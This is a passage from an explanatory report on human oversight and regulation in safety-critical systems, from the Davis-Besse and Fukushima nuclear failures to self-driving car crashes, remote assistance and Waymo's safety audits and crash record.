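The NRC also had a chance to find the damage sooner. In 2001, after inspectors found dangerous cracks in nozzles at another plant, it asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its next refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the NRC accepted a compromise that let it run until 16 February 2002.

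Later that year, the NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced this decision. He also found that the agency had in effect demanded proof of danger before ordering a shutdown. This misplaced the burden of proof, because the only way to get that proof was to shut down the reactor and inspect the lid.

A separate NRC task force blamed the agency, the company and the wider industry for failing to follow up on what they already knew about leaks and corrosion. It found that the NRC had not put together the information available to its staff. FirstEnergy also gave the agency some false information. In 2006, its subsidiary that ran the plant agreed to pay $28 million and admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC. As with the 737 MAX, the regulator depended on the company for much of its information.

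Davis-Besse was an extreme case of a common problem. Kelly and Boring reproduce an analysis of 37 incidents at nuclear plants, which counted the mistakes that had gone unnoticed until they contributed to one. Fifteen of the mistakes were failures to correct a known deficiency, ten were failures to spot a problem from trends and earlier reports, and seven were failures to respond to warnings from the industry or from inside the company. Somebody could have acted on all of these faults without another inspection.

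A good record can make this worse. In a 2009 speech that Kelly and Boring quote, NRC chairman Dale Klein warned that excellence can lead to complacency. The NRC had regarded Davis-Besse as a well-run plant, which made it easier to accept an innocent explanation for the rust.

The 2011 disaster at Fukushima Daiichi showed what can happen when a regulator is too close to the industry. An earthquake and tsunami cut off the Japanese plant's power, and three reactors melted down. Its owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could be far higher than the plant's defences allowed for, but hadn't strengthened those defences. The safety regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and called the disaster man-made. Kierans and colleagues cite research by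 Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japan's system had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while maintaining formal compliance. In 2012 Japan replaced the regulator with one outside the ministry. That removed an obvious conflict of interest, but independence alone wouldn't have led the NRC to recognise the rust at Davis-Besse.

### What nuclear regulators say about AI

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Britain, the United States and Canada jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a non-binding set of shared principles. The regulators want developers to start from existing nuclear safety practice, and to pay particular attention to how bad the consequences would be if the AI failed and how much it can do without a person.

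They advise developers to design the whole system to stay safe when the AI is wrong. This applies Sizewell B's approach to a component even harder to analyse than ordinary software. If a conventional protection system can shut down the reactor whatever the AI does, an assessor doesn't have to prove that the AI almost never fails. But the conventional system must be separate, because an AI that also controlled that system's sensors or maintenance schedule could weaken both systems at once.

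The regulators also ask developers to consider the people who will work with the AI and to manage the system throughout its life. But human oversight can't play the same role as a simple backup. An operator who has to notice that an AI's advice is wrong may share its mistake, particularly if the operator sees the same data and hears the AI's explanation first. This would be at least moderate dependence in THERP's terms, and perhaps high.

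The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI classifies possible uses by how much the machine decides. At the lowest level, AI gives information to a person, who makes the decision, and at the highest it acts without human intervention. Early uses have been near the bottom of this scale. In late 2024, for example, the Diablo Canyon plant in California introduced a generative AI tool to help staff search its huge collection of technical documents. Such a tool doesn't control the reactor, but staff might miss an important maintenance record if the search doesn't return it.

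AI may affect nuclear safety through licensing documents sooner than through the control room. In 2025 Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced a project to use AI to draft the engineering and safety reports that companies submit for a licence, with people reviewing and correcting the drafts. Like the developers who started from GPT-4's code reviews, these reviewers will start from an AI's draft, and they may also tend to concentrate on what it already contains.

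The NRC's reviewers may also have less time to catch what the companies miss. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and gave it until November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations. A deadline doesn't have to make reviews worse if the agency meets it by cutting unnecessary work. But if AI lets companies write longer applications faster, each reviewer will have more to read in the time allowed, as happened to the code reviewers at the software company that doubled its output.

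## Incident reports on the humans who supervise self-driving cars

The supervisor of a self-driving car often has to catch a mistake while the car is moving, without the chance to go back over it that someone reviewing a reactor application has with a difficult page. Much of the evidence about these supervisors comes from the NTSB, which investigates road crashes as well as air accidents.

### Four kinds of supervisor

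| Supervisor | What they see | How long they have | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver in a test car | The road, from the driver's seat | Often a few seconds or less | Steer and brake |
| Owner of a car with driver assistance | The road, from the driver's seat | Often a few seconds or less | Steer and brake |
| Monitor riding in a robotaxi | The road, often from the passenger seat | Often a few seconds or less | Usually tell the car to stop |
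| Remote assistant | Pictures and data that the car sends | As long as the car can safely wait | Answer questions and suggest what to do |

A safety driver is trained and paid to watch the car, while an owner may have bought the system to relax. Robotaxi companies sometimes keep an employee in the car when they launch a service, as Tesla did in Austin in June 2025.

Remote assistants generally can't steer or brake. Tesla's staff are an exception and can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Remote assistants usually get involved when the car asks for help, so they can't be expected to catch a mistake that the car's software hasn't flagged. The other three can catch such a mistake if they are watching.

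### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own automated driving system, with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator:

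| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
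| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds off braking for a second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holds off braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

Whenever the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane, not that she would cross in front of the car. The software also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew people did this, because it trained its operators to watch for them.

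Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when it began. If the car could no longer avoid a collision after the delay, it would slow gradually, even though braking hard could soften the impact.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber's system switched these off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes were not able to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path, assuming the car's sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's automatic braking avoided her in 17 simulations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

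These decisions left the operator as the main protection, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads that evening. On her first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

She could respond to a clear signal. About 19 minutes before the crash, an alert indicated that the automated system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The final alert came only 0.2 seconds before the crash.

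The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Two seconds is the more realistic figure, because the car was coming out of a curve when it first detected her, and drivers in a curve don't usually look that far to the side. That isn't long for someone who has watched a car drive itself for 19 minutes. In a visibility test after the crash, a police officer could see a colleague standing in the woman's place from 637 feet away, but he was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

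### Who was checking on the operator

Uber banned phone use and filmed each operator, so it could have discovered that this operator was breaking the rule. Supervisors told investigators that they rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had watched this operator's recordings before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, had never received a reprimand and had won a performance award.

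Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators using their phones. It fired nine and retrained the others. Uber kept records of a check only if it found a violation, so the total number of checks is unknown and these cases don't show how common phone use was.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other used a laptop to note anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to enter, and gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. Nobody sat beside her who might have noticed the television show playing on her phone, although a second person can become complacent too.

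The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This fits Ben Green's warning that human oversight can shift the blame onto the person who was supposed to catch the error.

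When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's safety systems on and removed the one-second delay. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, Uber's updated software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, which would have prevented the crash even with an inattentive operator.

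The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require safety reports from companies that test such cars, and to check that the companies' plans included adequate monitoring of operators. By 2021, the NTSB had rated NHTSA's response to both requests unacceptable, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

### Owners who stop watching

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. In May 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot drove under a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. In January 2018, another Tesla using Autopilot hit a parked fire engine in Culver City, California. The NTSB included the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable cause of both crashes.

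Autopilot monitored drivers by sensing force on the steering wheel, but a driver can have their hands on the wheel without looking at the road. On the Williston trip, it was on for 37 minutes and detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds in total. In March 2018, a Tesla steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. The car hadn't detected his hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash, and the NTSB concluded that he had probably been distracted by a game on his phone.

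Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's warnings. The following April, NHTSA finished an investigation of Autopilot and reported 211 crashes in which a Tesla hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. It immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the recall was adequate, because crashes had continued. We can't calculate how often drivers failed to step in from the 211 crashes, because NHTSA had no count of the times they stepped in successfully.

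Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on certain highways, uses a camera on the steering column to watch the driver's eyes. This should work better than sensing their hands. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes that happened eight days apart in 2024 and killed three people.

In the first, in San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a car that had stopped in the middle lane. In the five seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. He spent much of the remaining time looking at the central screen, probably at the navigation. The monitoring system classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no warning.

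BlueCruise warned drivers only after they had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance back restarted the count. A driver could therefore repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance back for 0.2, watching the road about 4% of the time without triggering a warning. At 75 mph, a car travels about 540 feet in 4.9 seconds.

The second crash, in Philadelphia, showed that the camera also couldn't distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held up in the same line of sight. That driver had probably been using her phone, but she was also impaired by alcohol and driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, so better monitoring might not have prevented the crash.

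Ford designed its cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, because the sensors might mistake a bridge or sign for a stopped car. Ford didn't expect the separate emergency braking to respond reliably in those conditions either. Like Uber, Ford had limited the car's braking to avoid false alarms and was relying on a person to deal with the real hazards. The owner's manual warned drivers to keep watching the road, but didn't specifically mention the 65 mph limit.

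Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum that Ford staff monitored. A manufacturer that learns of fatal crashes this way probably doesn't know how often its drivers miss less serious hazards.

In March 2026 the NTSB called for federal standards for driver monitoring, which the United States still lacked. It also asked Ford to make its system add up short glances away from the road and recognise when a driver is looking at a phone.

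### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody inside illegally passed a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. The NTSB hadn't yet determined the probable cause, and Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months.

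It was a clear morning. The bus had stopped on a road with two lanes in each direction and no central divider, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Events then unfolded in this order:

1. The Waymo approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
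4. A fourth car passed the bus, in the lane beside the Waymo.
5. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and a car behind it followed.

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them driven by people. Nobody was hurt.

Answering "no" to this question could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals weren't active, and either would be enough for the car to drive on. A yes-or-no question also doesn't allow the answer "I can't tell". The NTSB doesn't explain what the assistant meant or whether the screen offered any other answers.

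It also doesn't describe what the assistant could see. The first three cars passed between the Waymo and the bus, so they may have briefly blocked the view. Flashing lights can look unlit in a still picture or a short clip. The other cars driving past might also have suggested that the bus wasn't loading. A person at the roadside could have walked a few steps or watched for longer, while a remote assistant depends on what the car's cameras capture and the connection transmits.

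Waymo told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its cars can reject an assistant's suggestion, and every other company in the inquiry similarly said its cars would ignore dangerous advice. This protection could work well if an assistant told a car to drive into a wall that its sensors had clearly detected. It is much weaker when the car requests help because its software can't interpret the scene. In Austin, the car had stopped correctly but proceeded after an assistant gave it the wrong answer.

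A wrong "Yes" from the assistant would have made the car wait unnecessarily, perhaps for a minute, but a wrong "No" could have killed a child. Waymo could reduce this risk by requiring a second assistant to confirm a "No" near a possible school bus, though both assistants might make the same mistake if they saw the same pictures.

Waymo had already recalled its software in December over illegal passes of school buses. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the company had attributed those earlier incidents partly to a software problem. In January, the assistant's answer also contributed to an illegal pass. Many of Austin's incidents are known because its school buses carry cameras that record passing cars. Koopman points out that reports from Atlanta depended on someone happening to see a robotaxi break the law.

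### How companies staff remote assistance

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote assistants. None of the seven companies would disclose how often its assistants help the cars. Markey's office also published no figures for how many assistants each company employs, how long they train or how often they give wrong answers. An outside firm has audited Waymo's remote assistance, but it examined how the company trains and manages its staff and didn't count their mistakes.

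The inquiry did find out where the assistants work and how long signals take to reach them. Half of Waymo's assistants are overseas, including some in the Philippines. They must hold a local driving licence but don't need an American one. The other companies have no overseas assistants, and nearly all of their assistants have American licences. At Motional, the exceptions are a few people who can't get a licence because of a disability.

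Markey's office argues that assistants without an American licence may not know American traffic rules. The concern is reasonable for school buses, since the rules for passing them vary between countries. But the assistant in the Austin case was in Michigan, so overseas staffing doesn't explain that mistake. A licence wouldn't necessarily have prevented it either, since five human drivers also passed the bus.

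Most of the companies reported an average one-way delay of 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's was 150 milliseconds for American assistants and 250 for those overseas. May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Some research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but Markey's office found no comparable threshold for remote assistance.

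A car travelling at 30 mph moves 11 feet in 250 milliseconds, so a delay of that length could matter a great deal to someone steering it remotely, but it matters much less to someone answering a question from a stopped car. In Austin, another car had time to pass after the question was sent and before the assistant answered, so the assistant's response time was probably more important than the network delay.

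A company that plans for the average number of requests may also have too few assistants when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymo cars stalled at intersections and some blocked emergency vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. Waymo said its cars could treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes sent an assistant a request to confirm, and that a surge in these requests had delayed the answers.

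### Mistakes that supervisors catch

These incidents make supervisors look worse than they probably are. If an assistant correctly tells a car to wait for a school bus, nobody investigates. Suppose assistants answer 10,000 difficult questions and get 20 wrong, while the cars acting alone would have got 200 wrong. The assistants have prevented 180 mistakes, but outsiders can learn only about the 20 wrong answers, and only if somebody notices them.

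Uber's records provide limited evidence of operators' successes. Before the Tempe crash, its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents, none of which involved hitting a pedestrian. Operators may have prevented some collisions by braking in time, although the software and the pedestrians themselves must have prevented many too. In one of the recorded crashes, an operator hit a parked car after taking control to avoid an oncoming one, and may have prevented a much worse crash.

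Remote assistants also help after a collision. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) is a preliminary account of a Waymo hitting a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January. The girl, who had run into the road from between stopped vehicles, had minor injuries. An assistant in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Without remote staff, an empty car would have to rely on its software or a bystander to do this.

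Companies could also test remote assistants with planted faults, as Ghanem recommends for reviewers. Airports already test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Waymo, for example, could mix recordings of school buses with their lights flashing into live requests and count how often assistants answer "No". The tests would have to include busy periods, when assistants have less time to look.

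## Safety-case audits of self-driving cars, set against road data

A remote assistant can usually help a driverless car only when the car requests it, so somebody has to judge whether the cars will drive safely on their own before a company sends them out without drivers. The company argues that they will in a safety case, which an outside auditor may examine. Waymo's cars have now driven hundreds of millions of miles without a driver, so we can compare what its auditors examined with what later went wrong.

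### How a safety case works

A safety case begins with a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe to carry passengers in Austin without a driver". Nobody can test that directly, so engineers divide it into narrower claims until they can support each one with evidence. They must also explain why the narrow claims, if true, would establish the broad one. The assessor looks for reasons to doubt the evidence or the explanation.

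One branch of the argument might deal with the danger that the car drives past a stopped school bus and hits a child crossing the road. A simplified version could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Question from the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises a stopped school bus and its signals | Results on recordings that developers kept out of training | Do the recordings include low sun and buses half hidden by traffic? |
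| The car stays still until the signals are off | Simulated and test-track encounters | Could any other rule in the software make it move? |
| If the car is unsure, a remote assistant answers correctly | Records of assistants' answers | How often are they wrong when they are busy? |
| Software updates don't undo any of this | The same tests, repeated for each release | Do the tests cover the parts of the software that changed? |
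| The company will notice if the car gets it wrong | Monitoring of cars in service | Has anyone compared its results with footage from school buses? |

Suppose the company supports the claim about staying still with 300 simulated encounters, all of which the car handled correctly. A car that wrongly drove off at one stopped bus in 1,000 would pass that test 74% of the time. Ruling out that failure rate would take about 3,000 encounters by the formula for failure-free tests, and they would have to resemble real ones. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. At 3,000 encounters a week, a one-in-1,000 fault, which the 300-encounter test would probably miss, would cause about three illegal passes a week.

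Waymo's cars developed a fault of this kind in 2025, which the company described in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed the cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

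An assessor could have correctly confirmed that the cars recognised school buses and stopped for them, and still missed this fault. To find it, the assessor would have had to ask what a car would do if the rule about stopping for a bus conflicted with the rule about getting out of the bus's way.

The rule about making way also predated the fault. An assessor who approved the software in July 2025 might have been correct at the time, but by mid-September most of the fleet was running a different version. MCAS also expanded beyond what Boeing's safety assessment covered, though over years rather than weeks.

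### What the standards ask of an assessor

Companies often build their safety arguments around three standards, none of which American federal law requires them to follow.

ISO 26262, published in 2011, covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics and software, such as a computer that fails while the car is turning. Engineers grade each hazard from A to D according to how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could avoid the harm. For grade D, the most demanding, the assessor must come from a different department or organisation, with separate management and resources and no responsibility for releasing the product. For grade C, the assessor need only come from a different team. The assessor examines the developers' work and recommends accepting it, accepting it with conditions or rejecting it.

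Waymo's cars arguably didn't malfunction when they drove past school buses, because the software followed its rules and the rules were inadequate. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such dangers, which arise when a system works as designed but the design can't handle the situation. Developers look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as glare that hides a bus's lights, and try to reduce the number of dangerous situations they don't yet know about. Before release, someone must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Unlike ISO 26262, the standard doesn't set levels of independence for that person.

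UL 4600 (2020), a standard for self-driving vehicles written mainly by Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, requires a safety case and gives a very long list of things the case should consider. An independent assessor checks whether the case covers them and whether the evidence supports the claims. The assessor can work for the same company, and the standard sets no minimum for how well the car must drive. Under the standard, companies should also choose measurements that would show when a claim in the safety case has become false. For example, a company could track how many times its cars illegally pass a school bus per 1,000 encounters.

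In its *Computer-Driven Vehicle (CDV) Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025), the advocacy group Center for Auto Safety urges regulators to ask whether a company has passed a safety-case audit by competent independent auditors. It also points out a weakness in the definition of safety that many developers take from ISO 26262, "absence of unreasonable risk". A car that meets this definition still carries risks that its developer considers reasonable but that the public may not. The group wants companies to disclose those risks before anyone decides that a car is safe enough.

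These standards define independence in organisational terms, so even an assessor from another company may miss hazards that the developer left off its list.

### Who has to approve the cars

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which mostly cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection, not driving software. Once cars are on the road, NHTSA collects crash reports, opens investigations and can press for a recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days and fix it. For Waymo, which owns its cars, a recall usually means a software update and a report to NHTSA.

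California also requires permits, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate ones for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering a service to the public. Companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. The DMV completed a major revision of its rules in April 2026. In drafts, it proposed requiring safety cases and more detailed reports from companies, and allowing itself to restrict a permit, for instance to certain roads or weather, instead of suspending it.

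Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires government authorisation before a car can legally drive itself. The government's safety principles must aim for these cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver. A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised car drives, and independent inspectors can investigate incidents. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information. As of 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

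On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case and show, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, that the car is at least as safe as a competent human driver. They must also have an audited safety management system, fit the cars with data recorders, and monitor and report on how the cars perform in service, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

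The forum adopted these requirements in two forms. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 gives other countries, including the United States and China, a text to turn into national law. The American delegate said her government would publish the draft for public comment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). But because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, an American version wouldn't necessarily give a government assessor the power to stop a launch.

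| Regime | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicle | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
| California | The state issues permits | The state can restrict or suspend them |
| UK Act of 2024 | The government authorises the vehicle | Inspectors investigate, and the government can withdraw authorisation |
| UN Regulation 185 | An authority assesses the safety management system and safety case | The manufacturer monitors and reports |

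### What TÜV SÜD examined at Waymo

In 2025, Waymo hired TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, to do two audits. Waymo said the audits took several months and that it was the first self-driving company to complete audits of this kind.

TÜV SÜD audited how Waymo manages and assesses its safety case. Its auditors read the company's policies on writing claims, finding evidence and keeping the case up to date, and interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. The auditors concluded that Waymo followed all the guidance in a document on assessing safety cases from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, and met the requirements of ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases.

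The other audit covered remote assistance. The auditors examined how Waymo trains its assistants and runs the programme, and watched operations on site for several days. They confirmed that Waymo followed the consortium's guidance on when and how to use remote assistance.

As Waymo describes the work, the auditors checked the procedures for building the safety case, not whether its argument was right. Those checks are useful, because a company with no orderly way of updating its safety case would probably miss faults. But an auditor could confirm that each claim has an owner, some evidence and a review date without asking whether a car might drive off because its software infers that it is blocking a bus. The 2011 edition of ISO 15026-2 similarly sets requirements for the structure and contents of an assurance case, but not for the quality of those contents.

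Companies normally pay for audits like these. Waymo didn't say in its announcement what it paid, and it didn't link to either report, so outsiders can't check which objections the auditors raised or how Waymo answered them. Industry groups also wrote the guidance the auditors used. The announcement is therefore weak evidence of how safely the cars drive, though the auditors may have done good work.

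Assessors can also test the car itself. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested, and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. They also found dangerous situations that nobody had known the system handled badly. Autoware isn't comparable to a commercial robotaxi, so we can't apply these results to Waymo. But outside testers can find faults this way without relying on the developer's account of the system, though to find a fault with school buses they would need to include the right kind of encounter in their tests.

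### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
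| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

Waymo's percentages imply about 3 crashes with serious injuries, 183 with any injury and 80 with an airbag deployment. The intervals in the last column are calculated from those counts with the same kind of Poisson method Waymo uses, treating the human rates as exact. They account for chance but not for mistakes in the comparison. The serious-injury count could rise, because Waymo marks the severity of a crash as unknown until it obtains the police report.

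This total is almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show a lower death rate than that of human drivers. But their figure assumed no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In one, in January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so crashes like this one are part of its record. That record is still weak evidence about deaths, though it is strong evidence about injuries.

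The human rates come from police crash records and estimates of total mileage. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

These adjustments make a large difference. The adjusted human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles. If Waymo's method overstates the human rate in San Francisco, the Los Angeles rate provides a stricter comparison, and Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is still 73% below it.

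Other differences are harder to correct for. Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo acknowledges that it doesn't have the data to adjust for time of day. Critics also object that new cars with expensive sensors are being compared with all human drivers, including those who are distracted or in old cars. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), these critics think the results mainly demonstrate the value of automatic emergency braking.

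Insurance data provide a partial answer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study in which the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with those of human drivers. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars. Modern safety features therefore seem to explain little of the difference.

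The best check from outside Waymo is a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation. Its researchers read federal crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that, over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates behind the 68% figure as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

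The difference varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute relied on Waymo for its mileage figures. Other companies don't have to publish comparable figures, so researchers can't calculate their rates. Infobae reports that the institute's president, David Harkey, warned that the current data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

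Lacking mileage data, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the kinds of crashes driverless cars and human drivers have, so it can't show which crash more often. In Waymo's own data, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes, which made up almost half of its cars' injury crashes.

Raw crash counts make Waymo look much worse than crash rates do. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November. But Waymo does most of the driverless driving in the state, and it must report any contact that causes damage. In 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, no vehicle's speed changed by 1 mph or more. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*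 reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars, while its crash rate per mile was falling.

### The school bus fault and its fix

On 22 September 2025, Waymo's monitoring recorded what the company now considers the first case of the school bus fault. The same day, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. A media report about the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened before, because the cars were driving about two million miles a week.

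In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in illegal passes and found the cause. The company installed a fix on all its cars between 5 and 17 November, and decided in December to file a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions. Peña said Waymo was proud of its safety record but that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better" (Michigan Public, 2025).

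Austin's school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo believed the fix had made its cars better than human drivers at dealing with school buses. Some of the cars in those incidents may not have had the fix yet, since Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November. The delay can't explain the incident of 12 January 2026, when a remote assistant wrongly told a car that there was no school bus with active signals in view.

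In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

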